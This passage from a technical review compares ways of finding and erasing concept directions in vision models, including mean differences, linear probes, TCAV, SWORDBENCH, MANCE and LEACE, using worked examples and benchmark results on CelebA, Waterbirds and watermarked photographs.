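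Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes decoders that put weight on sources with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying (0.6, 0.5) by Σ gives (0.11, 0), which points along δ again.

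The example is one setting of a toy experiment by Pahde and colleagues, who prove that the probe tilts away from δ in this way. (They print the off-diagonal covariance with the opposite sign, which reverses the tilt but doesn't change its size.) In a second toy experiment, they multiply one number by 1,000. This makes the concept's shift in that number 1,000 times larger and an unregularised logistic probe's weight on it 1,000 times smaller, so the probe's direction depends on the units.

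Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also changes the probe's direction. For ridge regression, a common kind of probe, it is equivalent to adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ. Adding 1 in the example changes the probe direction to (1.6, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.95 with δ. A very strong penalty makes the probe direction nearly identical to that of the mean difference. So two testers who both report "a linear probe" may be using quite different directions.

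Perfect accuracy on the training images doesn't show that a method has found the right direction. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. But the representations had far more dimensions than there were images, and a linear classifier can then usually separate even random labels. AUC should be computed on held-out images, and even then it measures only how well the direction detects the concept.

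### Alignment and detection in real networks

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in trained networks, using three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- **Skin lesions.** They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 images in eight classes.
- **Hand X-rays.** They brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups, in a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. Brightness affects the whole picture, so unlike a timestamp it has no location.
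- **FunnyBirds.** They made a new version with ten classes. One part defines each class, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape or a red wing, and all other parts are random. Each class has 500 training and 100 test images.

They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers. The results here come from their February 2024 revision; the version published in 2025 adds ReXNet and Vision Transformer models. They compared four linear probes with what they call a pattern-based direction. For a concept that is either present or absent, this direction is the mean difference.

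In VGG16, the mean difference had higher alignment than a support vector machine (SVM), a probe that looks for the widest gap between the two groups. This held at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, although the SVM had the higher AUC. The other probes and networks showed the same general pattern. Rescaling the representations before training improved the probes' alignment, but it remained below that of the mean difference. The neurons with the largest weights in the mean difference's timestamp direction responded to timestamps, while several of those in the SVM's direction responded to unrelated features.

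They don't specify which images they used to find the directions for the alignment test, so it's unclear how strongly the result supports the mean difference. If they used the same pairs that supplied the references, the comparison is close to circular. The average of h(xᵢ⁺) minus the average of h(xᵢ⁻) is exactly the average of the rᵢ, so the mean difference would score nearly as high as any single direction can. The probes' lower scores would still show that a probe misses the shift even with perfect pairs to learn from.

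Results from Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the mean difference works without pairs. They found watermark directions for CLIP from 500 pairs of the same photograph with and without the watermark, and again from watermarked photographs and different clean ones, then projected each direction out. The word "husky" had lowered accuracy on cats, and 40% of that loss remained after removing the direction found with pairs, compared with 36% for the one found without them. For "church" on goldfish, the figures were 17% and 15%. LAT, which takes the main axis along which the individual differences vary, restored all the lost accuracy with pairs, but without them it made the classifier worse than the watermark had. Averaging cancels the other differences between unrelated photographs, whereas those differences can determine the axis that LAT finds.

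The alignment check also has to be repeated wherever someone wants to intervene. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) describe earlier findings that the same concept gives different directions at different layers, and that a direction can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

### Testing whether the network uses the concept

Kim and colleagues use their concept activation vectors in a test called TCAV, which measures whether a concept affects a classifier's answers. For an image x, the tester computes the sensitivity

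S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

where f is the score for a class, such as "zebra", and the gradient ∇f lists how fast that score changes as each number in the representation changes. S(x) is positive if a small step along the concept direction raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept consistently favours the class, a score near 0 that it counts against it, and a score around 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

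An inaccurate direction can make this test fail completely. In the example with two numbers, a linear classifier that uses only the second number has gradient (0, 1). The concept changes only the first number, so it can't affect the classifier, and the sensitivity along δ is 0. Along the probe direction, however, the sensitivity is 0.5 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. That score would normally count as strong evidence that the classifier relies on the concept.

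The direction also varies with the random sample of other images that testers usually compare with the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may stay unstable even when N is large. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny error in the direction determines whether it counts as positive. In the example, the sensitivities of all the images would change sign together, and the score would jump between 0 and 1.

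Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the test with different random images, averaging the scores and checking that the result is statistically significant. This protects against random variation but not against a probe's tilt, because the tilt would appear in every run and look highly significant.

The correct TCAV score is normally hard to determine because nobody knows which concepts a network uses. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each FunnyBirds class by one part and randomizing the rest, so a network that classifies the birds well must use that part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the best possible result was a distance of 0.5. The mean difference reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the probes did not. In ResNet18, every method reached it.

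The researchers attribute the ResNet18 result to its last layer, where sensitivity to the concept spreads over the whole image. In VGG16, the sensitivity is concentrated around the relevant part, and noise in a probe's direction elsewhere in the image can outweigh it. With the SVM, this noise gave the wrong sign for some wing images. TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity, which a direction can get right even when it is far off, so the perfect scores don't show that the directions in ResNet18 were accurate. Measuring the distance from 0.5 is even more lenient, because a direction that pointed backwards for every image would also get a perfect score.

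### Using the directions to correct a classifier

Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to stop classifiers from relying on timestamps and brightness. They retrained each network for ten more rounds with an added penalty, the square of the network's sensitivity along the concept direction. This retraining permanently changes the weights, and if the direction is wrong, the network learns to ignore the wrong feature.

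They tested the corrected networks on clean images and on images with the artefact added. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Best probe" is whichever of the four probes did best on the altered images.

| Network | Artefact | Altered images: uncorrected | Altered images: best probe | Altered images: mean difference | Clean images: uncorrected → mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 | 78 → 78 |
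| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28 | 37 | 69 | 82 → 80 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 | 76 → 75 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 54 | 60 | 73 | 84 → 76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 | 79 → 74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55 | 55 | 61 | 87 → 86 |

The mean difference did best in five of the six cases. The largest gain was for timestamps in VGG16. In that case, the share of the network's decision that a separate attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 54% with the best probe.

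ResNet18 is the exception. For brightness, logistic regression reached 74% and the SVM 73%, against 67% for the mean difference. For timestamps, the mean difference did best on altered images but lowered accuracy on clean ones by eight points, while the probes lowered it by two at most. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the brightness direction. This is plausible because all the brightened X-rays come from one age group, and all the timestamps are on melanomas. If the comparison images came from every class, the mean difference would also contain part of what distinguishes that age group, or melanomas, from the other classes, and penalising it would damage the classifier.

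The advantage was also much smaller for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. The researchers cut out plasters, rulers and pen marks using automatically estimated outlines and pasted them onto test images. In VGG16, accuracy on images with rulers was 72% before correction, 77% with the best probes and 79% with the mean difference. Accuracy on images with pen marks stayed at 75% with every method. In EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference lowered accuracy on images with plasters from 82% to 79%, while the probes left it unchanged. These artefacts had affected the classifiers less, so there was less to correct, and the estimated outlines added errors.

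Together, the experiments support using the mean difference to change a representation and a probe to detect a concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend probes for classifiers that take concept readings as input, where accurate detection matters more than the exact direction.

### Choosing the comparison images

The mean difference is accurate only if the noise is unrelated to the concept. In Waterbirds, the bird is correlated with the background, which is why random comparison images gave Zaigrajew and colleagues directions for the bird. By Wenkmann and Garreau's result, more random images would make the direction more stable, but it would still converge to the wrong direction, the mixture g + 0.84b derived in the previous section (g for the background, b for the bird).

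Comparing backgrounds within one kind of bird, as Zaigrajew and colleagues then did, is a form of stratified sampling. A tester who wants one direction for both kinds of bird can average the two differences:

v = ½[(mean of landbirds on water − mean of landbirds on land) + (mean of waterbirds on water − mean of waterbirds on land)]

If bird and background have additive effects, both brackets equal g. But the random error is larger, because each bracket's precision depends mainly on the size of its smaller group. With only 56 waterbirds on land, the second bracket has more than four times the variance it would have with 500 images in each group.

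Zaigrajew and colleagues keep the two comparisons separate, so their directions can be checked without pairs. The "land" and "water" directions come from different birds, but they should be exact opposites if both capture only the background. The table gives their cosine with the sign reversed, so 1 means they are exact opposites.

| Encoder | AUC for land / water: SVM | AUC for land / water: mean difference | Agreement: SVM | Agreement: mean difference |
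|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DINOv2 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In all three encoders, the SVM detects the background better and the mean difference agrees better across birds, although for SigLIP the gap in agreement is tiny. Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern with inserted artefacts. The low agreement in DINOv2 could come from the small samples, or the encoder may represent a change of background differently for different birds. Pasting the same birds onto both backgrounds would distinguish between these explanations.

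Stratified sampling also helps with CelebA's moustache label. Almost all the faces with moustaches are labelled "male", so a tester can't compare women with and without moustaches. Comparing men with moustaches to men without them removes most of the confusion with gender, though the resulting direction may not apply to women's faces.

When the tester doesn't stratify, probes have an advantage over mean differences. Nearly all the faces with a necktie are also labeled "male", but gender varies among the faces without one, so training a probe partly discounts gender, while the mean difference includes it in full. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) note that CelebA concepts such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in pictures of men, tend to get similar directions. In the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, a concept's highest cosine similarity with any other CelebA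 concept in DINOv2 averaged 0.82 for mean differences and 0.17 for SVMs. Some of that gap may reflect real overlap between concepts, but much of it probably comes from attributes that the sampling left unbalanced.

Stratifying works only for labelled attributes. If the background is unlabelled but the object's outline is known, a tester can randomise the background instead. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) reports an experiment that placed objects on photographs of other places, abstract patterns and generated scenes. Directions and similar concept representations learned from these images differed strongly from those learned from the originals and detected the concepts better, with little extra effort.

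## Measuring removal and side effects across methods

Deleting a concept direction from a representation can do harm even when the direction detects the concept well, and it can work even when detection is poor. Zaigrajew and colleagues built SWORDBENCH to measure this. They applied the same removal step to directions found by 16 methods and recorded how much lost accuracy it restored and how much it reduced other accuracy.

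### How the comparison works

CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP each turn a photograph into a final vector of 768 numbers. The researchers leave these encoders unchanged and train a small classifier on the vectors, using a single linear layer or a network with one hidden layer, whichever does better on validation images. They find a direction for each concept, usually from 500 images with the concept and 500 without it. Then they project that direction out of the test vectors and run the same classifier again.

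They chose projection because it has no strength to tune. If a tester adds or subtracts a vector instead, the strength that restores the most accuracy may not be the one that does the least damage. The tester then has to report a different strength for each measure or merge the measures into one score. In their language benchmark, Wu and colleagues merge their measures with a harmonic mean, which Zaigrajew and colleagues think may bias the tuning.

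The researchers also left out two stronger erasers. INLP repeats the projection, training a new classifier each time, until no linear classifier can find the concept. Because concept directions overlap, each extra round risks deleting something else, and the tester would have to choose the number of rounds for each concept. LEACE needs an estimate of how all 768 numbers vary together, and the researchers considered their samples too small for that. This reason is fair for the small ISIC dataset but less convincing for CelebA, where they could have used more of the 162,770 training images. The benchmark therefore ranks directions under one simple operation, and a stronger eraser might remove concepts that this operation leaves behind.

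### The measures

Detection AUC works as in the previous section. Two further measures compare the concept directions with one another. Write v_c for the direction of concept c, scaled to length 1. Maximum similarity is its highest cosine similarity with the direction of any other concept j:

MS(c) = max over j ≠ c of (v_c · v_j)

Cross-concept robustness is the share of the detection AUC that remains after projecting out whichever other concept hurts it most:

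CCR(c) = min over j ≠ c of [ AUC of v_c after removing v_j / AUC of v_c ]

The two are closely related. After someone removes v_j, the reading along v_c becomes

v_c·h − (v_c·v_j)(v_j·h)

If the two directions are perpendicular, the second term is zero and detection can't change. High robustness therefore partly restates low similarity, and the two are strongly correlated on CelebA. Maximum similarity also ignores directions that point opposite ways, which interfere just as much. Waterbirds therefore required absolute values, because its "land" and "water" directions are nearly opposite.

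The other two measures involve the classifier. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on images that never had the concept:

CD = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on clean images after removal

Steering disparity needs counterfactual pairs. It is the share of the accuracy lost to the concept that is still missing after removal:

SD = (clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the concept)

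Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clean photographs right, 50% of their watermarked copies, and 80% of the watermarked copies after removal. The disparity is (90 − 80) / (90 − 50) = 0.25, so a quarter of the accuracy loss remains. A disparity of 0 means removal recovered all the lost accuracy, 1 means it recovered none, and anything above 1 means it lowered accuracy further.

The researchers report collateral damage as an absolute value in their main results on natural images, so readers can't tell from those results whether an edit raised or lowered accuracy on concept-free images.

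### Three names for the mean difference

Three of the 16 methods are the same method. FastCAV, which Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, proposed as a quick replacement for the SVM, takes the vector from the average of all images to the average of the concept images. With n_c concept images averaging μ_c and n_r other images averaging μ_r, that vector is

μ_c − (n_c μ_c + n_r μ_r) / (n_c + n_r) = [n_r / (n_c + n_r)] (μ_c − μ_r)

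This is the mean difference multiplied by a constant, which disappears when the vector is scaled to length 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues derive the result for groups of equal size, where the constant is ½, but the result holds for groups of any size. The third method is the pattern-based direction of Pahde and colleagues from the previous section. In the experiments, the three directions had cosine similarities above 0.99 and identical scores. Two of the sparse autoencoder variants coincide for the same reason, which leaves 13 distinct methods.

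Schmalwasser and colleagues also show when FastCAV would match a linear SVM. Both groups of images must be normally distributed with equal, uncorrelated spread, and nearly every image must help to determine the SVM's boundary. The last condition is plausible in their experiments, which used 120 images at a time in spaces that could have over 100,000 dimensions. With about 1,000 images and 768 dimensions, the two methods no longer match at all.

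### Natural faces favour the probes

The table gives averages for DINOv2 over the 39 CelebA concepts. The classifier's task is "male", and collateral damage is in percentage points. S&PTopK builds its direction from a few selected features of a sparse autoencoder. AurA uses images that lack the concept only to choose which entries of the representation to include. PCA uses the axis along which representations vary most.

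| Method | Detection AUC | Maximum similarity | Cross-concept robustness | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| S&PTopK | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AurA on autoencoder features | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 8.26 |
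| LAT | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.77 |

The gap between the SVM and the mean difference is just as clear in the other encoders, at 0.20 against 17.6 points in CLIP and 0.32 against 11.3 in SigLIP. More data would probably not help the mean difference, which had settled by about 300 images per group. The probes were still improving at 500.

Moustaches show where most of the damage probably comes from. As noted earlier, nearly all the training faces with a moustache (99.96%) have the label "male". Of those without one, about 39% do. Let m be the shift that a moustache causes in the representation and g the shift from women's faces to men's. If the two simply add up, the mean difference is

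m + (0.9996 − 0.39)g ≈ m + 0.6g

Removing this "moustache" direction also removes some of the information the classifier uses to recognise men. The amount lost depends on the relative size of the two shifts. If they are perpendicular and m is half as long as g, which seems reasonable for a small detail of the face, a classifier that reads along g is left with only 41% of the original difference between men and women. Faces without moustaches are affected too, since the projection applies to every vector.

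An SVM takes in less of g, for the reason given earlier for neckties: gender varies among the faces without the concept.

Related work found the same entanglement when adding concepts instead of removing them. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to add a necktie to a face along a pattern-based direction, and the edit could also add a moustache. *ICON decomposition* (2026) attributes such failures to analysing one concept at a time, which makes it impossible to separate a concept's own contribution from the contributions of everything correlated with it. By that argument, probes could fail in the same way, although they did much better on these faces.

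Erogullari and colleagues try to fix the problem by finding all the directions together. They stack the directions as the rows of a matrix C and add a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_direction + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between concepts, so the penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. In experiments on CelebA and FunnyBirds, the directions became almost perpendicular with little loss in detection AUC. But AUC is a weak check on whether a direction is still correct, as the previous section explained. With a very large α, the method would return arbitrary perpendicular vectors. Some concepts also overlap for good reason. For example, "smiling" and "high cheekbones" have similar directions in CelebA, and a smile raises the cheeks.

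### How much of the damage comes from the sampling

The CelebA result may largely reflect the choice of comparison images rather than the mean difference itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe balancing the number of images with and without each concept, but they don't mention balancing men and women within those groups, although they did balance the birds in Waterbirds. Comparing men with moustaches to men without them, as suggested earlier, would remove most of g from the direction.

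The Waterbirds results suggest that this matters. The table gives collateral damage in percentage points for directions found within one kind of bird.

| Encoder | Land: SVM | Land: mean difference | Water: SVM | Water: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| SigLIP | 11.6 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

With the birds held constant, the mean difference does less damage than the SVM in CLIP and SigLIP, and only slightly more in DINOv2. The 15-point penalty from CelebA does not appear here. However, the evidence is limited to two concepts, and some of the groups are very small. If these figures are also absolute values, some of the "damage" could be improvement, because removing the background should help a bird classifier.

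The projection formula may account for part of that penalty as well. Projection deletes the whole reading along v, including any part that all faces share, while the classifier's threshold stays where it was. Subtracting the average representation μ first would avoid this:

h′ = h − (v·(h − μ))v

This version removes the differences along v and leaves the average face in place. SWORDBENCH doesn't include it, so its results don't show how much of the damage comes from the direction and how much from the missing correction.

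### Watermarks favour the mean difference

The ranking reverses on watermarked photographs. The next table gives steering disparity for directions found from pairs covering all ten classes. The first row expresses the accuracy lost to each watermark as a number of photographs, based on 50 test images per class.

| Method | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish |
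|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs lost to the watermark | 21 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Linear SVM | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Mean difference | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| AurA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.18 | 0.13 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Most methods caused little or no collateral damage, so they differed almost entirely in how much they removed. The SVM detects the watermark at least as well as the mean difference in every column, but it leaves two to four times as much of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

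The probable explanation is that each method has its own kind of error, and the dataset determines which one matters. The mean difference includes whatever else varies with the concept, which is very little when the images are exact pairs. A probe's direction deviates from the concept's shift to cancel unrelated noise, even with exact pairs. On CelebA, this deviation seems to do less harm than the gender information in the mean difference.

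The SigLIP figures rest on very few photographs. A disparity of 0.11 for "husky" means that about one of eight cats stayed misclassified, while the SVM's 0.39 means that about three did. The margin of error for the mean difference is given as 0.00, but it covers five repetitions that presumably changed the images used to find the direction and kept the same 50 test photographs. It does not measure how the method would do on other cats. The CLIP results involve more photographs and agree with the SigLIP results, which makes the overall ranking more believable than any single SigLIP figure.

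The choice of pairs also affects which method does better. When the researchers used only pairs from the affected class, logistic regression recovered everything for goldfish in CLIP, while the mean difference left 0.08 unrecovered. Logistic regression was also slightly better for cats in SigLIP, leaving 0.09 against 0.11. The mean difference remained better in the other two cases.

Zaigrajew and colleagues say that only LAT consistently restores accuracy on watermarks. This holds for pairs drawn from all classes, except that a version of the mean difference that uses medians ties with LAT on goldfish in SigLIP. With pairs of goldfish alone, the mean difference did better, leaving 0.08 in CLIP and 0.15 in SigLIP, while LAT left 0.20 and 0.42. LAT also fails badly without pairs, as the previous section described. Its success still supports one of the benchmark's main findings, that detection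 scores don't predict removal, because its directions for watermarks had AUCs of only 0.74 to 0.86, while nearly every other method scored above 0.95.

### Noise and blur barely recover

Most methods detect glass blur and shot noise with AUCs of 0.99 or 1.0, but removing the directions they find restores almost none of the lost accuracy. With SigLIP, removing the mean-difference direction leaves 96% of the accuracy loss from noise and 91% of the loss from blur, and removing the SVM direction leaves all of both losses.

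The full results, most of which are in the appendix, don't support the researchers' claim that PCA achieves the best steering disparity on these corruptions and consistently the lowest collateral damage.

| Encoder and corruption | PCA | Mean difference | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, noise | 0.70 | 0.82 | PCA, 0.70 |
| CLIP, blur | 1.12 | 1.15 | PCA, 1.12 |
| DINOv2, noise | 2.3 | 0.97 | Mean difference, 0.97 |
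| DINOv2, blur | 1.29 | 1.03 | S&PTopK, 0.94 |
| SigLIP, noise | 0.93 | 0.96 | PCA, 0.93 |
| SigLIP, blur | 0.91 | 0.91 | AurA, 0.81 |

PCA ranks first in three of the six cases, but in one of them, blur with CLIP, the classifier still did worse after the removal than with the blur alone. In both DINOv2 cases PCA is the worst of all 16 methods, and on noise it also has the highest collateral damage, at 0.40 points. The only sizeable recovery is PCA's on noise with CLIP, where 70% of the loss remains.

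These failures don't necessarily count against the methods. Noise may have destroyed details that the encoder needed, or the corruption may move different photographs in different directions, in which case deleting one direction can't undo it. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, but a tester could start by training a new classifier on the corrupted vectors. If the classifier does well, the information is still there, and the methods failed because they deleted only a single direction.

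### Sparse autoencoders

The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder per encoder to represent the 768 numbers as 24,576 features, with 64 active at a time, and then applied several of the methods to these features. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders in the language benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but on images the outcome depends on the measure.

Passing the mean difference through an autoencoder mostly didn't help. On CelebA with DINOv2, it did slightly more damage than the plain version (16.2 points against 15.3). With CLIP, 0.95 of the accuracy loss caused by the "husky" watermark remained, compared with 0.40 for the plain version.

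S&PTopK, which discards most of the features, caused 0.00 points of collateral damage on CelebA faces in CLIP and 0.03 in SigLIP, the lowest or nearly the lowest of any method. It did worse in DINOv2 (0.42), possibly because that autoencoder reconstructs its vectors less accurately. On watermarks, S&PTopK failed to recover 60% to 75% of the lost accuracy. The researchers conclude that filtered autoencoder features are worthwhile on complex datasets with many overlapping concepts but add only overhead on simple ones. The same results could also mean that the method changes little on any dataset, which would look like precision on faces because nobody measures what was removed there.

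### What low collateral damage can hide

An edit that does nothing has zero collateral damage, and the benchmark contains a case close to this. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, PCA's directions detected the background with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. Because its directions had so little to do with the background, PCA had the lowest collateral damage of all 16 methods for "land" (0.07 points) and nearly the lowest for "water" (0.10).

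On CelebA with DINOv2, AurA on autoencoder features did only 0.01 points of damage, less than the SVM. But its average maximum similarity was 1.00, so each concept's direction was almost identical to some other concept's, and deleting it can hardly remove one attribute precisely. Including a random direction among the methods would help readers judge these scores, because it would show how little damage an arbitrary edit does.

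Low damage is a good result only if the method also removes the concept. SWORDBENCH doesn't measure removal on natural images, because steering disparity needs counterfactual pairs, which CelebA lacks. The SVM's 0.02 points of damage on CelebA may therefore reflect precise removal, weak removal or both. Its results on watermarks, where it left 39–83% of the loss in place, are a reason to suspect weak removal.

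The Counteranimal experiment comes closest to testing whether removing a concept helps on natural photographs. The researchers removed all the background directions from CLIP's vectors, trained a new classifier on the edited vectors, and tested it on animals in unusual places. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with AurA, 1.9 with the SVM and 1.4 with the mean difference, and fell by 1.8 with LAT. These changes are small and have no margins of error. The SVM detected backgrounds perfectly but didn't produce the largest gain.

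### Measuring removal without pairs

A tester can check removal on natural images by training a new probe after the edit. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) do this for all 40 CelebA attributes, using a smaller version of CLIP. They edit the vectors, train a small nonlinear network to predict the attribute from them, and define leakage as the amount by which its accuracy exceeds that of always giving the more common answer. To test for side effects, they train probes for other attributes and measure how much the edit lowers the probes' accuracy, separately for the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated. When the target is "male", the correlated set includes lipstick, heavy make-up and "no beard".

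They also limit the side effects, for example to an average loss of one or three points on the five other attributes, and compare only edits that stay within the limit, so a method can't win by removing everything along with the target attribute. A method's average leakage has to be read alongside the number of attributes for which it stays within the limit, because a method that succeeds only on easy attributes will have a misleadingly good average.

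INLP and LEACE, the two erasers that SWORDBENCH left out, stayed within the limits for most or all attributes but left 4–7 points of leakage. This is expected for LEACE because its guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the new probe is nonlinear. The researchers' own method, MANCE++, applies LEACE and a second simple correction, then repeatedly edits each vector to cause errors in a nonlinear probe, moving it only in directions in which similar natural vectors vary. MANCE++ brought leakage close to zero. With highly correlated attributes as the other attributes, it covered 19 of the 40 attributes under the stricter limits and 34 under the looser ones. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, covered 2 and 15.

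Three details of the protocol call for caution:

- **Rare attributes hide leakage.** Only about 4% of CelebA faces have a moustache, so always answering "no moustache" is about 96% accurate. If the test sample keeps that proportion, leakage can't exceed about four points, even if the edit removed nothing. Reporting the new probe's AUC would avoid this.
- **The samples are small.** Avitan and colleagues use 1,200 training and 300 test images per attribute, so one test image is a third of a point. A probe with more training data might recover more.
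- **Iterative methods get more attempts.** The researchers evaluate every step of an iterative method on the test images and report the best one within the limit, while LEACE gets a single attempt.

Their measure of side effects also differs from collateral damage. A new probe can adapt to vectors that an edit has shifted, so its accuracy shows whether the information is still there, whereas the same shift may push many inputs across the decision threshold of a classifier already in use. A tester who plans to keep the existing classifier has to measure its accuracy directly, as SWORDBENCH does, and use a new probe to check the removal.

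## Auditing erasure when the attribute is correlated with the task

When the concept is correlated with the task, training a new probe after an edit can be a misleading test of what the edit removed. In CelebA, for example, smiling faces usually have high cheekbones, so a probe can predict cheekbones well just by detecting smiles. An eraser that prevents this has to interfere with smile detection, and it may still leave information that distinguishes high cheekbones among smiling faces.

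He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear classifiers can't avoid this conflict, then measure it on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and on hospital X-rays. They are concerned with privacy, as when a hospital shares representations of its X-rays so that others can train a classifier for one diagnosis, but wants to reveal as little as possible about anything else.

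### What LEACE guarantees

Linear guardedness is the formal name for the goal of concept erasure, that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. The guarantee covers any convex loss, a broad class of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression. It requires equal averages for images with and without the attribute or, equivalently, zero covariance between the attribute and every number in the representation. *LEACE* achieves this with the formula

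h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the rescaled mean difference, Σ^½ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from h. For a yes-or-no attribute, this removes one direction out of, say, 768. Like the corrected projection in the previous section, the formula leaves the average representation unchanged.

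If a logistic probe is trained on the same images used to fit LEACE, it will get an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the erased vectors, whatever else they still contain. LEACE makes the group averages equal, so the best the probe can do is set all its weights to zero and give every image the same score, and AUC counts ties as half. The result is therefore evidence only that the code works, not that the attribute is gone. He and colleagues got exactly 0.5 for every attribute pair, encoder and data split, although nonlinear classifiers could still detect the attributes with average AUCs near 0.9.

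On new images, the averages no longer match exactly because the tester estimated them from a finite sample. The squared size of the remaining difference is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of images, so a linear probe on held-out images usually scores somewhat above 0.5.

### Splitting the covariance

Call the task label Y (smiling) and the attribute Z (high cheekbones). He and colleagues measure the association between them by

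β = Pr(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

Someone who knows only the task label can predict the attribute with an AUC of ½ + |β|/2. The researchers call this imputation and permit it, because recipients are supposed to learn the label. They want to prevent conditional leakage, which is information about the attribute that the representation reveals among images with the same task label.

The covariance between representation and attribute divides along the same line:

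cov(h, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The share of images with Y = 1 is q. For each value of the label, c is the covariance between representation and attribute among those images, ρ is the share of them with the attribute, and μ is their average representation. The first two terms are the part within task labels. The last term runs through the label, and it is large when the label is strongly associated with the attribute and clearly visible in the representation. (The moustache direction in the previous section probably did so much damage because of this last term.)

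Suppose each face is represented by two numbers, and that smiling adds 2 to the first and high cheekbones add 1 to the second. Half of all faces smile and half have high cheekbones, but 75% of the faces with high cheekbones smile, against 25% of the others, so β = 0.5. The part within labels is then (0, 0.1875) and the part through the label is (0.25, 0.0625). Their sum is (0.25, 0.25), which points along (1, 1). A linear eraser has to delete that direction, leaving only the first number minus the second.

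| Face | Representation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, high cheekbones | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Smiling, no high cheekbones | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Not smiling, high cheekbones | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Not smiling, no high cheekbones | (0, 0) | 0 |

Faces with high cheekbones now average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and faces without them average 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5, so the attribute is linearly guarded. But among smiling faces, those with high cheekbones still score 1 and the others 2. Among faces that aren't smiling, the scores are −1 and 0. Anyone who knows whether a face is smiling can therefore tell from its score whether it has high cheekbones.

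The general proof takes one step. After erasure the total covariance is zero, so the two parts have to cancel (primes mark values after erasure):

(1 − q)c₀′ + qc₁′ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁′ − μ₀′)

If the task label and the attribute are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is nonzero. Then either μ₁′ = μ₀′, so no linear classifier can detect the task label any more, or at least one of c₀′ and c₁′ is nonzero, so the attribute remains linearly readable within a task label.

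Perfect nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the representation is fully independent of the attribute but still informative about an associated task label, it must depend on the attribute within labels. The theorem also doesn't guarantee erasure within labels when β is zero. LEACE removes a single direction, so some attribute information remains whenever the attribute is encoded in different directions for the two labels.

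### What the erasure costs

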